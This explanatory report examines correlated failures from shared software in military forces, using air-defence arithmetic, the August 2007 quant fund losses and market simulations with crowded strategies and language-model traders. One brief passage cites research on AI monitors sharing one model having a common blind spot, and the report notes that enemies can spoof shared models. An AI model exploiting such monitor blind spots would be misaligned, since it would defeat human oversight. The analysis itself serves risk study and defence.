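# Correlated Failures in Military Automation: Strategy Crowding and Algorithmic Monoculture

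## What it means for automated systems to fail together

A correlated failure occurs when several systems fail on the same occasions more often than they would if each failed independently. This matters wherever people rely on having more than one of something, such as aircraft engines or lenders. In a well-known case from August 2007, a number of funds that traded by similar computer rules lost money at the same time. Armed forces and alliances are now adopting software that many units share. Each copy may well be better than whatever it replaced, but it remains uncertain how many units will fail together when the software is wrong.

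### The terms

The term "correlated failure" describes a statistical pattern without specifying its cause. A common-mode failure is a correlated failure with a single shared cause, such as a software flaw present in every copy. The safety glossary of the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, uses a narrower definition. It defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more components from a single event or cause, and calls it common-mode only if the components also fail in the same way. The possible causes it lists include design deficiencies, maintenance errors, natural phenomena and the saturation of signals. If jamming blinds one radar and fills another's screen with false targets, the failures have a common cause but not a common mode. This distinction doesn't help a commander who was relying on the second radar, so for most military purposes "common-mode" can cover both kinds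 of failure.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and traces the worry to farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole crop of a single variety. Monoculture can exist for years without any failure. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, widens the definition to include shared algorithmic components. The wider definition is more useful for defence, since two products with different names and contractors may contain the same model. The opposite condition, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms, is called polyculture.

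Strategy crowding, which is similar to monoculture, occurs in markets when many traders hold similar positions because they follow similar rules, even if they share no code. Crowding causes losses through coupling, where one system's action changes what another system detects or must do. When one fund sells, the price falls, and every other fund with the same shares loses money.

Coupling can spread failures between parts that have nothing in common. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. A repair tag on the control panel hid the light for a valve that someone had left closed. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safeties had come on, but none addressed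 the actual fault. Scharre calls such a plant "tightly coupled," meaning that failures pass from part to part with too little slack for people to step in. Monoculture and tight coupling can each occur in a force without the other, and they call for different remedies.

### Ten air-defence batteries

Suppose that ten air-defence batteries watch the same airspace and that each misjudges an illustrative 1% of contacts (objects on the radar that the crew must identify). Over 10,000 contacts, each battery gets about 100 wrong, so the ten together produce about 1,000 wrong verdicts, whatever software they run.

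If ten batteries each misjudge 1% of 10,000 contacts and all run the same model on the same data, they all misjudge the same 100 contacts. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten misjudge a given contact is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The table sorts the contacts by how many batteries misjudge them.

| Batteries wrong about the contact | Ten copies of one model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
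| None | 9,900 | about 9,044 |
| One | 0 | about 914 |
| Two | 0 | about 42 |
| Three to nine | 0 | about 1 |
| All ten | 100 | effectively 0 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose each of *n* batteries has error rate *p*, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for identical errors. The average number of batteries wrong about a contact is *np*. The variance, which measures how far the number swings around that average, is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. Correlation affects only the variance. For the ten batteries, the average is 0.1 whether they err independently or are copies, but the variance is 0.099 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Testers who score a single battery in an acceptance test can therefore estimate *p* but not *ρ*, however many contacts they run.

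Real forces fall somewhere between the two columns. Batteries with unrelated software still tend to misidentify the same aircraft with a broken transponder, because some contacts are hard for any system to identify. Two copies of one model may disagree if their radars track the aircraft from different angles.

Copies of one system do not always do worse than independent systems. Suppose ten batteries each misidentify 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile, and each fires without consulting the others. If 10,000 friendly aircraft come within range of all ten, at least one battery will fire on about 956 of them if the batteries err independently, but on only 100 if the batteries are copies that make the same errors. Independence helps when a battery that is right can make up for one that is wrong, for example by giving a second opinion before firing or by forming a second layer of defence behind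 the first.

### Why clustering matters more in war than the average

Armed forces depend heavily on backups. A commander who holds a battery in reserve, or relies on an ally's battery across the border, is counting on it to work when the first one fails. An incoming missile would get past ten independent batteries unchallenged only if all ten misjudged it. But if each battery misjudges one missile in a hundred, ten identical batteries would still let one in a hundred through, because they would all misjudge the same ones. The extra nine add ammunition and coverage but don't make a missile more likely to be recognised. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, gives this as one reason why a classical reliability model may dangerously understate risk. The problem is also hard to see in advance because, as the IAEA glossary notes, a fault in a backup may stay hidden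 until the backup is needed.

Timing also matters, because an army that can replace losses spread over time may not survive the same losses in one night. A software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in all others of its type, so Scharre asks militaries to consider what he calls aggregate damage potential, the harm those weapons could do if they all began to fail at once. His worst case is mass fratricide, with large numbers of weapons turning on friendly forces, and he holds that the danger remains even if each weapon fails less often than a human-controlled one would. People, he argues, err idiosyncratically, and thousands of them will hardly ever make exactly the same mistake in the same way. He probably overstates the contrast, since soldiers learn one doctrine and read the same intelligence summaries, so human errors cluster too. Still, few if any human habits seem as uniform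 as copies of the same software.

War also differs from the ten-battery example because contacts do not arrive at random. An enemy who discovers what fools the model will send more of it. Scharre lists spoofing (feeding a system false data) and exploiting predictable behaviour among the ways to do this. If every battery runs a copy of the same model, one such discovery works against all of them, and the 1% measured on a test range is no longer the relevant rate. Branko Ruzic's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) cites an incident in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed its two crew. He treats that as the failure of a single battery's identification system, and expects a comparable fault today to reach every node that runs the same AI model. His article is an opinion piece that uses an invented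 scenario instead of data, but the reasoning is sound for identical copies on similar inputs.

The subtler harm is that agreement between systems can mislead. Staff officers check a report by looking for a second one, and matching reports raise their confidence. Suppose that one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile and that the model misclassifies 1% of hostile aircraft and 1% of friendly ones. After one battery reports "hostile", the probability that the aircraft is hostile is about 9%. A second matching report from an independent battery raises it to about 91%, and a third to 99.9%. If the batteries run the same model on the same data, further reports add no information and the probability stays at 9%. An officer who treats ten such reports as independent will be almost certain that the aircraft is hostile, when there is about a 91% chance that it is friendly.

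*Scaling sameness*, from the Gradient Institute, points out that agreement among similar AI agents can come from a vulnerability they share, so correlated failure easily produces the very agreement that people take as a sign of reliability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a limit on how well AI monitors that share one underlying model can detect trouble in their common blind spot. Adding more of the same monitors does not improve this limit, and only monitors that observe in different ways can.

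### What the software does in a headquarters

The batteries are a simple case because each verdict is a yes or a no. Much of the newer software is used further back, in headquarters. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as Claude or Gemini, that its developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses. A decision aid is software that recommends an assessment, a target or a course of action to a person who decides, and it may contain a foundation model. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a typical use. Analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, then returns a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions, then revises the pairing when the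 target is about to move. A person authorises the strike, but the software has already determined which options that person sees. More than 100,000 personnel use one such tool, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that states that cannot afford to train their own model can license a commercial one, so several allies may end up with target lists produced using the same model.

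### The case for sharing

A shared model may be more accurate than anything a single unit or a small ally could build, and it keeps partners from contradicting one another. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that NATO officials at the Sigonella air station in Sicily have acknowledged that member states field AI systems with different confidence thresholds and operating rules, and that allies may therefore interpret the same data differently. A common system would fix this, but it would also move the alliance towards the left-hand column of the table.

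A more accurate shared algorithm can produce worse combined results, even in ordinary conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, with the hiring order chosen at random. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, they prove that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though their combined hires would have been better if both had used their own judgment. The firm that hires second does worse because it takes the runner-up from a list whose errors have already affected the first hire, whereas its own ranking would have been independent. Two allied staffs that divide up one ranked target list are in much the same position. The effect disappears once the algorithm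 is accurate enough, so it is an argument only against a shared model that is somewhat better than human judgment.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against its most common objection, that it shuts the same people out everywhere. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without work whether firms use one algorithm or many, and the runner-up at one firm may be hired by the next. This argument does not apply to air defence, where no quota fixes how many missiles get through. They concede that an applicant would have better chances with varied algorithms if every firm hired anyone above a set score, and a battery works the same way if it engages whatever scores above a threshold.

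They do accept a different objection, that monoculture loses the benefit of pooling varied judgments, and this one applies fully to military forces. They propose combining the varied algorithms into a single ensemble for everyone to use, which can do at least as well as the separate algorithms did, though they doubt that this is always feasible. A force needs to find out how many independent judgments lie behind a recommendation, which the number of contractors on the programme may not reveal.

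### Thin evidence, and the order of work

There is little direct research on military monoculture. Scharre's study is still the clearest statement of the problem, but it predates foundation models. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) covers the subject in one paragraph. It calls reliance on a single "best" model a predictable single point of failure and argues that commercial developers are unlikely to fix it, because the market rewards raw performance over survivability. Research on AI trading agents has gone further, but only in simulated markets, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) leaves open whether the same correlations arise in other domains.

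An answer therefore has to draw on four bodies of evidence, each with a gap. Finance has dated, measured losses, but those losses spread through prices, which battlefields lack. Software engineers have studied how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs, mostly with programs far simpler than a modern AI model. In AI evaluation, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that language models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but on test questions rather than radar tracks. Military incidents come from the right setting, but there are few of them.

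The analysis begins with the trading losses of August 2007 and later simulations of crowded trading, because they show each step by which similar rules lead to joint losses. It then examines which of those steps exist in armed forces and lists what a given force and its allies actually share. With that list, an analyst can test whether supposedly different models make the same mistakes and calculate the joint failure rate, the share of cases in which all of a given set of systems fail. The analyst then compares this rate with the independence baseline, the rate to expect if the systems erred independently. Simulated crises extend the analysis from misjudged contacts to bad advice. Remedies come last because most of them cost money or reduce accuracy or interoperability, and nobody can say whether they are worthwhile before knowing how much correlation there is to remove.

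## How similar funds lost money together in August 2007

By the second week of August 2007, some of America's most consistently profitable computer-driven funds had lost between 5% and 30% of their value since the start of the month, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended that week slightly higher. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) tried to reconstruct the episode from the outside and proposed the "unwind hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, one or more large funds closed out their positions quickly, and the sales moved prices. Other funds with similar holdings then lost money and began to sell too, which could happen even if no program was faulty.

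### Market-neutral funds and borrowed money

A hedge fund is a largely unregulated investment fund open to wealthy people and institutions. It can hold a share long, meaning it owns the share and gains if the price rises, or short, meaning it has borrowed and sold the share and gains if it can buy it back for less. A market-neutral fund keeps equal sums long and short. If the whole market falls by 2%, the fund loses on its long positions and gains about as much on its short ones, so its result should depend only on whether its long picks do better than its short picks. Quantitative funds, or "quants", make those picks by computer and may hold several hundred positions at a time.

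The difference in returns between good and bad picks is usually small, so funds borrow to magnify it. Leverage is the sum of a fund's long and short positions divided by its own capital. A fund with $100 million long and $100 million short on $100 million of capital has leverage of 2:1, the usual limit under an American rule called Regulation T, and a $2 million profit is a 2% return. Broker-dealers (firms that trade for clients and for themselves) follow different rules and can sometimes hold the same positions on $25 million of capital. Their leverage is then 8:1, and a $2 million gain or loss is 8% of their capital.

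The lenders, often brokerage firms known as prime brokers, hold the fund's positions as collateral. When those positions lose value, a broker may issue a margin call, a demand that the fund post more collateral or repay part of the loan, and a fund without spare cash has to sell assets. Because exchanges price shares continuously, a call triggered by a 20% loss comes the first time the portfolio reaches that level, even if prices recover immediately. A portfolio of assets that managers value once a month might go through the same dip without a call.

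### Simulating funds that publish nothing

Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's trades, and neither the funds nor their brokers were free to disclose them. They therefore took a simple trading rule that academics had described in 1990 and calculated what it would have earned each day on about 3,700 American shares. The rule is contrarian. It buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in proportion to the gap:

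*w*(*i*, *t*) = −(1/*N*) × [*R*(*i*, *t*−1) − *R*(*m*, *t*−1)]

Here *w* is the sum placed on share *i* on day *t*, negative for a short position. *N* is the number of shares, *R*(*i*, *t*−1) is the share's return the day before, and *R*(*m*, *t*−1) is the average return of all the shares that day. The positions add up to zero, so the portfolio is long and short by equal sums. It makes money when yesterday's price moves partly reverse, as they usually do, and loses when they continue. A large fund that sells the same shares for several days makes their prices keep falling, so heavy losses on the rule are a sign that somebody is liquidating.

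Khandani and Lo also had to guess how much the funds had borrowed. The rule's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, as investors put more money into pursuing the same profits. To earn in 2006 what the rule had earned in 1998 at 2:1 leverage, a fund would have needed about 7.8:1. They rounded this to 8:1 and multiplied the simulated returns by four. The figure is plausible, but they inferred it from the returns investors had come to expect, not from any fund's records.

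A year later, Khandani and Lo (2008) returned to the episode in a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, using records of about 805 million individual trades. They built five simulated "factor portfolios" that resemble what many quantitative funds held. Each month they ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index by five common measures. Three are value measures, which compare a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its share price. The other two, price momentum and earnings momentum, track recent growth in the share price and in earnings. For each measure, the portfolio bought the top tenth of companies and shorted the bottom tenth.

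The 2008 paper also ran the contrarian rule every five minutes, buying the tenth of shares that had just done worst and shorting the tenth that had just done best. This roughly imitates market-making, which means standing ready to buy from any seller and sell to any buyer. Market makers earn a little each time a price bounces back, and lose when prices keep moving one way.

### From July to 13 August

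The trouble began in mortgages and other credit. Two Bear Stearns credit funds collapsed in June, and in July the fund manager Sowood sold its portfolio to a rival after losing more than half its value. The signs in share prices were fainter. The three simulated value portfolios drifted down from the start of July while the two momentum portfolios rose. Trading also became more expensive. By 26 July, the 2008 paper's measure of how far a trade moves a share's price was about one and a half times its 2 July level.

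At about 10:45 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August, the portfolios based on book value and on earnings relative to price dropped suddenly, while the other three gained a little. By about 11:30 the market was back to normal. Khandani and Lo interpret this as a first, brief unwind by someone who was long on those two measures and short on the others.

Khandani and Lo date the larger unwind to Monday 6 August, from the opening of trading until about 13:00. It hit companies at the extremes of the factor rankings, especially financial firms. The daily contrarian rule still made money on Monday, so their 2007 paper, which had only daily prices, puts the first losses on Tuesday. The five-minute rule lost money on Monday for the first time since their trade records began in July.

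| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Contrarian rule at 2:1 | Contrarian rule at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

On Tuesday the selling continued in portfolios built on price momentum and cash flow, though the wider market rose. Wednesday was far worse, with the five-minute rule losing an average of 0.19% on each five-minute position. It took about 76 positions a day, so the losses added up to about 14% without borrowing. By that evening, Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities fund was down 18% for the month, according to press reports collected by Khandani and Lo.

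On Thursday the general market fell too, after the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds. Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful firms in the business, told investors that a key fund had lost 8.7% so far in August. Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%. By then, the simulated contrarian rule, at 8:1 leverage, had lost about a quarter of its capital in three days.

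On Friday most of the price moves reversed. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five factor portfolios were within 2% of where they had stood on the morning of the 8th, but many funds had not recovered. The Wall Street Journal reported on 14 August that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund had lost more than 30% in the previous week, and the bank's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, such a move would not be expected even once in the life of the universe. Khandani and Lo conclude that the risk models were wrong because they estimated volatility from a record that contained no mass liquidation, and treated volatility as external to the funds when the funds' own selling was causing it.

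### How one fund's sale became a loss for the others

To close out its portfolio, a market-neutral fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the shares it has shorted. Doing this quickly pushes down the prices of the shares it sells and pushes up the prices of the shares it buys, an effect called price impact. A second fund with the same positions then loses money on both its long and short positions. Balancing the two doesn't prevent these losses, because it protects only against moves that push all shares the same way.

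Suppose the second fund has $1 of capital, $4 of long positions and $4 of short positions, so its leverage is 8:1. The selling moves each side 1% against it. Its long positions fall to $3.96, and the cost of buying back its short positions rises to $4.04. The $0.08 loss reduces its capital to $0.92. Its positions still add up to $8, so its leverage has risen to about 8.7:1 without any trading. To return to 8:1 after this 1% price move, it must cut its positions by 8%, to $7.36.

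At leverage *L*, a small adverse move of *x* on each side forces a fund to cut its holdings by about *L* times *x*, so a fund at 2:1 would need to cut only 2% after a 1% move. The total loss also depends on how far those cuts move prices. Suppose that when all the funds in a strategy sell 1% of their holdings, prices move 0.1% against them, and that an outside sale first moves prices 0.2% against them. At 8:1, the funds cut 1.6%, which moves prices another 0.16% and forces another cut, and so on. The moves add up to 1%, five times the original one, and the funds lose 8% of their capital. At 2:1, the moves add up to 0.25% and the funds lose 0.5%. If selling 1% moved prices by 0.125% or more, the selling at 8:1 would continue until outside buyers stepped in.

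Crowding increases price impact. The more money follows one strategy, the more shares there are in 1% of its holdings, and the further prices move when everyone sells. Leverage determines whether funds buy or sell when prices fall. In the model in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), funds without borrowed money always buy, while funds with enough of it sell and push prices down further.

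The funds could end up with similar holdings without copying one another. Khandani and Lo point out that the funds searched the same historical data for patterns and so tended to find the same ones. Many also bought risk-management software from the same few suppliers, which would have tilted their portfolios in the same direction. Nobody outside the funds could compare their holdings, so this explanation is an argument rather than a measurement. The shared data and software are the closest the episode comes to algorithmic monoculture, although the funds used their own trading programs.

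A thought experiment in the 2007 paper shows how little the quality of the programs matters. In it, many funds follow a meaningless rule of buying every share whose official identification number is odd and shorting every share whose number is even. If one large fund abandons the rule in a hurry, all the others lose money, in proportion to the size and speed of the sale. A good rule that many funds follow would carry the same danger, so testing each fund's program on its own would not have revealed it.

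Market makers would normally have absorbed some of the selling. By 2007 much market making had passed from the exchanges' official dealers, who have a duty to keep trading, to hedge funds, which can stop at any time. Khandani and Lo suspect that many of these funds stopped on Wednesday 8 August, after two days of small losses led them to expect more selling than they could handle. With fewer buyers left, each further sale moved prices more. Those who stayed did well. The 2008 paper's daily contrarian portfolios set up on 8 and 9 August gained 8.2% and 9.0% over five days without extra leverage.

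### Testing the unwind hypothesis

One piece of evidence for a liquidation is that general news can't explain the contrarian rule's losses on 7 and 8 August. The S&P 500 rose on both days, and bonds, currencies and commodities did nothing unusual. The losses also varied with company size. When Khandani and Lo split the market into ten groups by size, several of the middle groups lost more over the three days than the market-wide rule did. Large funds would be expected to trade in those groups, since the smallest companies are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offered little profit. But not all the middle groups fit this pattern, as the sixth lost about the same as the market-wide rule and the seventh lost less.

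Trading volume provides a better test. If funds were closing out factor portfolios, the shares they hold, those at either extreme of the rankings, should have traded unusually heavily. The 2008 paper checked this for every trading day from January to November 2007. The five rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in turnover between shares in early August, compared with less than 5% on every day before July. On 8 August they also explained 13.9% of the differences in daily returns, the highest figure of the year. The turnover result counts against the rival explanation that investors had lost interest in cheap, financially weak companies because of the credit crisis. That could have pushed those shares down, but it does not obviously explain heavy trading at both ends of all five rankings.

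Analyses of other data reached similar conclusions. One by Goldman Sachs's asset managers, which Khandani and Lo cite, found signs of the same unwinding in Japan, Britain and continental Europe. MSCI's *Fast-moving Markets* reports that value, momentum and quality fell most of any investment styles in American shares that August. It attributes the sales to funds that ran several strategies at once and needed cash after mortgage losses. MSCI sells risk models to such funds, and Goldman had a large loss to explain, so neither is disinterested. Goldman's managers also wrote that nobody could have forecast the scale of the selling. That is only partly convincing, because the value portfolios had drifted in July and the cost of trading had been rising, although few people would have recognised those signs at the time.

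A comparison with August 1998 supports the view that crowding contributed to the 2007 losses. Russia defaulted on its bonds that month, and the fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered the losses that led to its rescue, but the contrarian rule made money on 18 of the 21 trading days. Khandani and Lo suggest three reasons why a credit crisis spread to market-neutral share funds in 2007 but not in 1998. In 1998, fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, less money followed share strategies of this kind, and the investors using them borrowed less. They think all three probably played a part, but the data cannot separate their effects.

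Researchers can still only infer who sold first. Khandani and Lo suspect it was a single fund or bank trading desk that had lost money on mortgages and sold its shares because they were easiest to sell. They note that funds usually finish valuing their portfolios several business days after a month ends, so 7 August may have been when some managers first faced their July losses. But they allow that several managers may have decided to borrow less without realising how many others held the same positions. The price data look the same either way. The distinction matters for prevention because a rule against forced sales would not stop a dozen prudent managers from reducing risk in the same week.

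The evidence that market makers retreated "starting August 8th", as the 2008 paper's abstract puts it, is also weaker than that wording suggests. Khandani and Lo give two reasons for the date. First, the factor rankings explained about as much turnover early in the week as on Wednesday the 8th, so heavier factor selling cannot account for the sudden jump in losses. Second, trades began to move prices much more than before, but Khandani and Lo date this change to Friday 10 August, two days after the supposed retreat. The five-minute rule kept losing money on the 10th and 13th, but those losses do not settle the date, because any steady one-way price move, including a recovery, hurts a market maker.

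Two sets of fund data fit this account less well. An index of equity market-neutral funds fell by only 0.39% in August, far less than the press reports would suggest. That monthly figure includes the rebound, and Khandani and Lo say that many of the funds best known for their losses did not report to the hedge-fund database they used. Still, the evidence that actual funds lost heavily together comes from newspaper accounts of a handful of them. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) examined which hedge funds bought or sold the same shares in each quarter. Similar buying reached an extreme in the third quarter, and the matching sales came in the fourth. If market-neutral funds had to liquidate in August, similar selling should have stood out in the third quarter. Quarterly holdings would miss a fund that sold on 8 August and bought back by the end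 of September, so this does not refute a brief unwind. It does suggest that funds' holdings were at least as similar after August as before.

The rebound is the strongest evidence that the price falls came from hurried selling. Prices would have stayed down if investors had learned something bad about the shares. When sellers merely need cash, prices recover once the selling ends and buyers notice the bargains. Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, likens the event to a crowd rushing out of a theatre. The published version compares the actual returns of a value-and-momentum strategy from 3 to 14 August with the path predicted by an earlier model of crowded selling, in which prices overshoot and then recover. Khandani and Lo had expected only a partial recovery, since funds that had cut their positions had less money to buy with, but the contrarian rule's returns for the whole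 week add up to a loss of just 0.43% at 2:1 leverage.

For a fund with borrowed money, the outcome depended on what it did before Friday. The simulated returns at 8:1 give these results for the week:

| What the fund did | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Kept its positions at their original dollar size throughout | −1.7% |
| Adjusted every evening to stay at 8:1 | −5.5% |
| Stayed at 8:1 until Thursday's close, then halved its leverage | −14.6% |
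| Stayed at 8:1 until Thursday's close, then sold everything | −23.6% |

The fund in the top row would have needed a lender willing to accept leverage of about 10.7:1 by Thursday evening. Cutting risk made sense for each fund individually, but the combined cuts deepened the fall and then locked in the losses. Khandani and Lo doubt that the funds could have agreed beforehand to borrow less, since each would have profited by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it.

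In 2007 the two researchers wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. They withdrew that claim in 2008 because they had come to think that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider market. A manager could see the fund's own positions and losses, but not how much money elsewhere was in the same trades.

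## What market simulations show about many traders using one strategy

In a simulated market, researchers set every trader's rule and can change how many traders share one while keeping everything else the same, whereas nobody can rerun August 2007 with the same funds holding different shares. If prices swing more widely when more traders share a rule, the similarity caused the difference, at least inside the simulation. These simulations began with a simple guessing game and now include markets in which AI models place the orders. Similar traders do great damage in some simulations but make prices more accurate in others.

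### The Minority Game

Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* introduced what became known as the Minority Game. In each round, an odd number of players choose side A or side B without consulting one another, and everyone on the less popular side wins a point. A market works somewhat like this, since a seller does best when most others want to buy.

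All the players see the same record of which side won each of the last *M* rounds. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible record. If *M* is 3, there are eight possible records, so each table has eight entries. Each player draws a few tables at random before the game begins. After every round, players give a point to each of their tables that would have picked the winning side, and they follow the table with the most points. Players who follow the same table always choose the same side, even though they don't copy each other.

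When *M* is 3 there are 256 different tables, but many differ in only a few entries and so give nearly the same advice. The number of substantially different strategies is only 2ᴹ⁺¹, or 16. The degree of crowding depends on how this number compares with the number of players, *N*:

*η* = 2ᴹ⁺¹ / *N*

When *η* is well below 1, many players share each strategy. Suppose *N* players divide evenly among *K* strategies, and each strategy picks a side by coin toss. The players then move in *K* blocks, and the typical gap between the two sides is *N*/√*K*. If every player tossed a separate coin, the typical gap would be √*N*. With *K* fixed, doubling the number of players doubles the gap in the crowded game, but widens it by only about 41% when players act independently.

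*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) gives more exact formulas for a version in which each player holds two tables. For 1,001 players, they give the following results.

| Rounds remembered (*M*) | Distinct strategies | Players per strategy | Typical gap between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | about 63 | 144 to 204 |
| 6 | 128 | about 8 | 51 to 72 |
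| 10 | 2,048 | about 0.5 | about 23 |
| Every player tosses a coin | – | – | about 32 |

With ten remembered rounds, the players spread themselves more evenly than they would by choosing at random, although each tries only to win. In Challet and Zhang's own runs, the swings also shrank as memory grew from six rounds to eight and then ten. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, players coordinate well when the number of distinct strategies is close to the total number of strategy tables they hold. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* calls the crowded range the "maladaptive phase" because the record there contains nothing that would help the players' strategies predict the next winning side.

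Challet and Zhang also tested copying by periodically replacing the worst player with a clone of the best one. When they gave some clones a new random table in place of an inherited one, the swings shrank over time. When they allowed only exact copies, clones of one successful player filled the population, and the result was "tremendous waste", with huge swings from one side to the other. The copied strategies had the best record in the game only while the other players used different ones.

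The game cannot show that crowding is always harmful, because its rules make the majority lose every time. In real markets, traders who join a crowd can profit for months.

### Price spikes faster than a person can react

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (*Scientific Reports*, 2013), Johnson and colleagues used the crowding ratio to explain real prices. They searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes, defined as at least ten consecutive ticks in the same direction that changed the price by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and found 18,520. About ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

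The sizes of events lasting more than a second fitted a power law, in which larger changes are steadily rarer, as is common in slower price movements. The fit broke down when Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, and the transition was complete at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, so they conclude that only machines can be trading at shorter timescales. A program that must act in milliseconds has to be simple and can use little of the price record. In the terms of the game, *M* is small, there are few strategies, and groups of programs happen to buy or sell together.

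The data establish that very fast spikes are common and that their sizes follow a different pattern from those of slower ones. The evidence for crowding is weaker, because Johnson and colleagues inferred a low *η* from the speed of the events without counting the strategies in use or identifying the traders. One large order that ran through all the waiting bids could also push the price down ten ticks in a row. They accept that other explanations may fit, and say that choosing between them may require data on who made each trade.

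### Funds that share holdings but not rules

Funds can also cause one another to fail without using similar programs, if they own some of the same assets. In *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012) modelled 10,000 institutions that invest borrowed money, which they call banks. Each bank divides its investments equally among a few of 10,000 assets, chosen at random, and holds $20 of assets for every $1 of its own capital. It does nothing until its losses exceed that capital, and then it fails and sells everything. Selling 10% of an asset cuts its price by about 10%. The researchers cut the price of one random asset by 35% and counted the failures that followed.

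At this leverage, a bank fails if its investments lose more than 5% of their value. A bank with one asset therefore fails when that asset falls by more than 5%, while a bank with ten can survive one of them losing half its value, and a bank with 20 can survive losing one completely. Diversifying protects each bank against any one bad asset, but each asset it adds also exposes it to forced sales by more of the other banks.

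The combined effect depends on how diversified the banks are. When banks hold fewer than about one asset each on average, their portfolios barely overlap and failures do not spread. When they hold many assets, each bank can absorb the losses caused by its neighbours' sales. Between these two levels, one bad asset can bring down a large part of the system, so banks that go from one asset to several can become safer individually while making the whole system more fragile. Near the upper end of this range, collapses are rare but bring down almost every bank, which Caccioli and colleagues call "robust yet fragile". A long record without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that such a system is safe.

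Crowding, measured here as the number of banks per asset, can raise or lower the risk that failures spread. When banks hold few assets, more banks per asset means more overlap between their holdings, which helps failures spread. When banks hold many assets, more banks per asset means each bank owns a smaller share of any asset, so a forced sale by one bank moves the price less.

Large collapses never occurred in the model below a leverage of about 12, whatever the diversification or crowding. Hedge funds may not be safe below that level, though. Khandani and Lo estimate that the 2007 funds had leverage of about 8:1, yet those funds seem to have forced one another to sell. Caccioli and colleagues note that banks in their model sell only after failing, whereas the 2007 funds had to sell while still solvent.

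### Markets of language models

In newer simulations, large language models follow plain English instructions to place orders. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) ran a market with eight traders, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two were told to be optimistic, two to speculate and two to act as market makers, while two had no particular style. The share they traded was worth $28, given its expected dividend and the interest rate. The price rose towards $28 when trading began at $14, but stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds when trading began at $56.

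Lopez-Lira warns that many traders built on one model might respond alike and destabilise a market. His experiment does not test this, because he never ran the same market with a mixture of models. The persistent overpricing in his simulation may come more from the set-up, which included optimists but no pessimists and did not allow short positions, than from the shared model. His more useful finding is that one model can play very different traders. The agents followed their instructions even when they lost money by doing so, so traders built on the same model need not use the same strategy.

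The most direct test of similarity is in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross, Andrew Lo (who had reconstructed the 2007 losses with Khandani) and three colleagues. Each market contained one model family, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As the researchers replaced random traders with copies of a model, the price followed the true value more closely for all three families. Similarity helped because the models had a signal of the asset's fair value and traded towards it.

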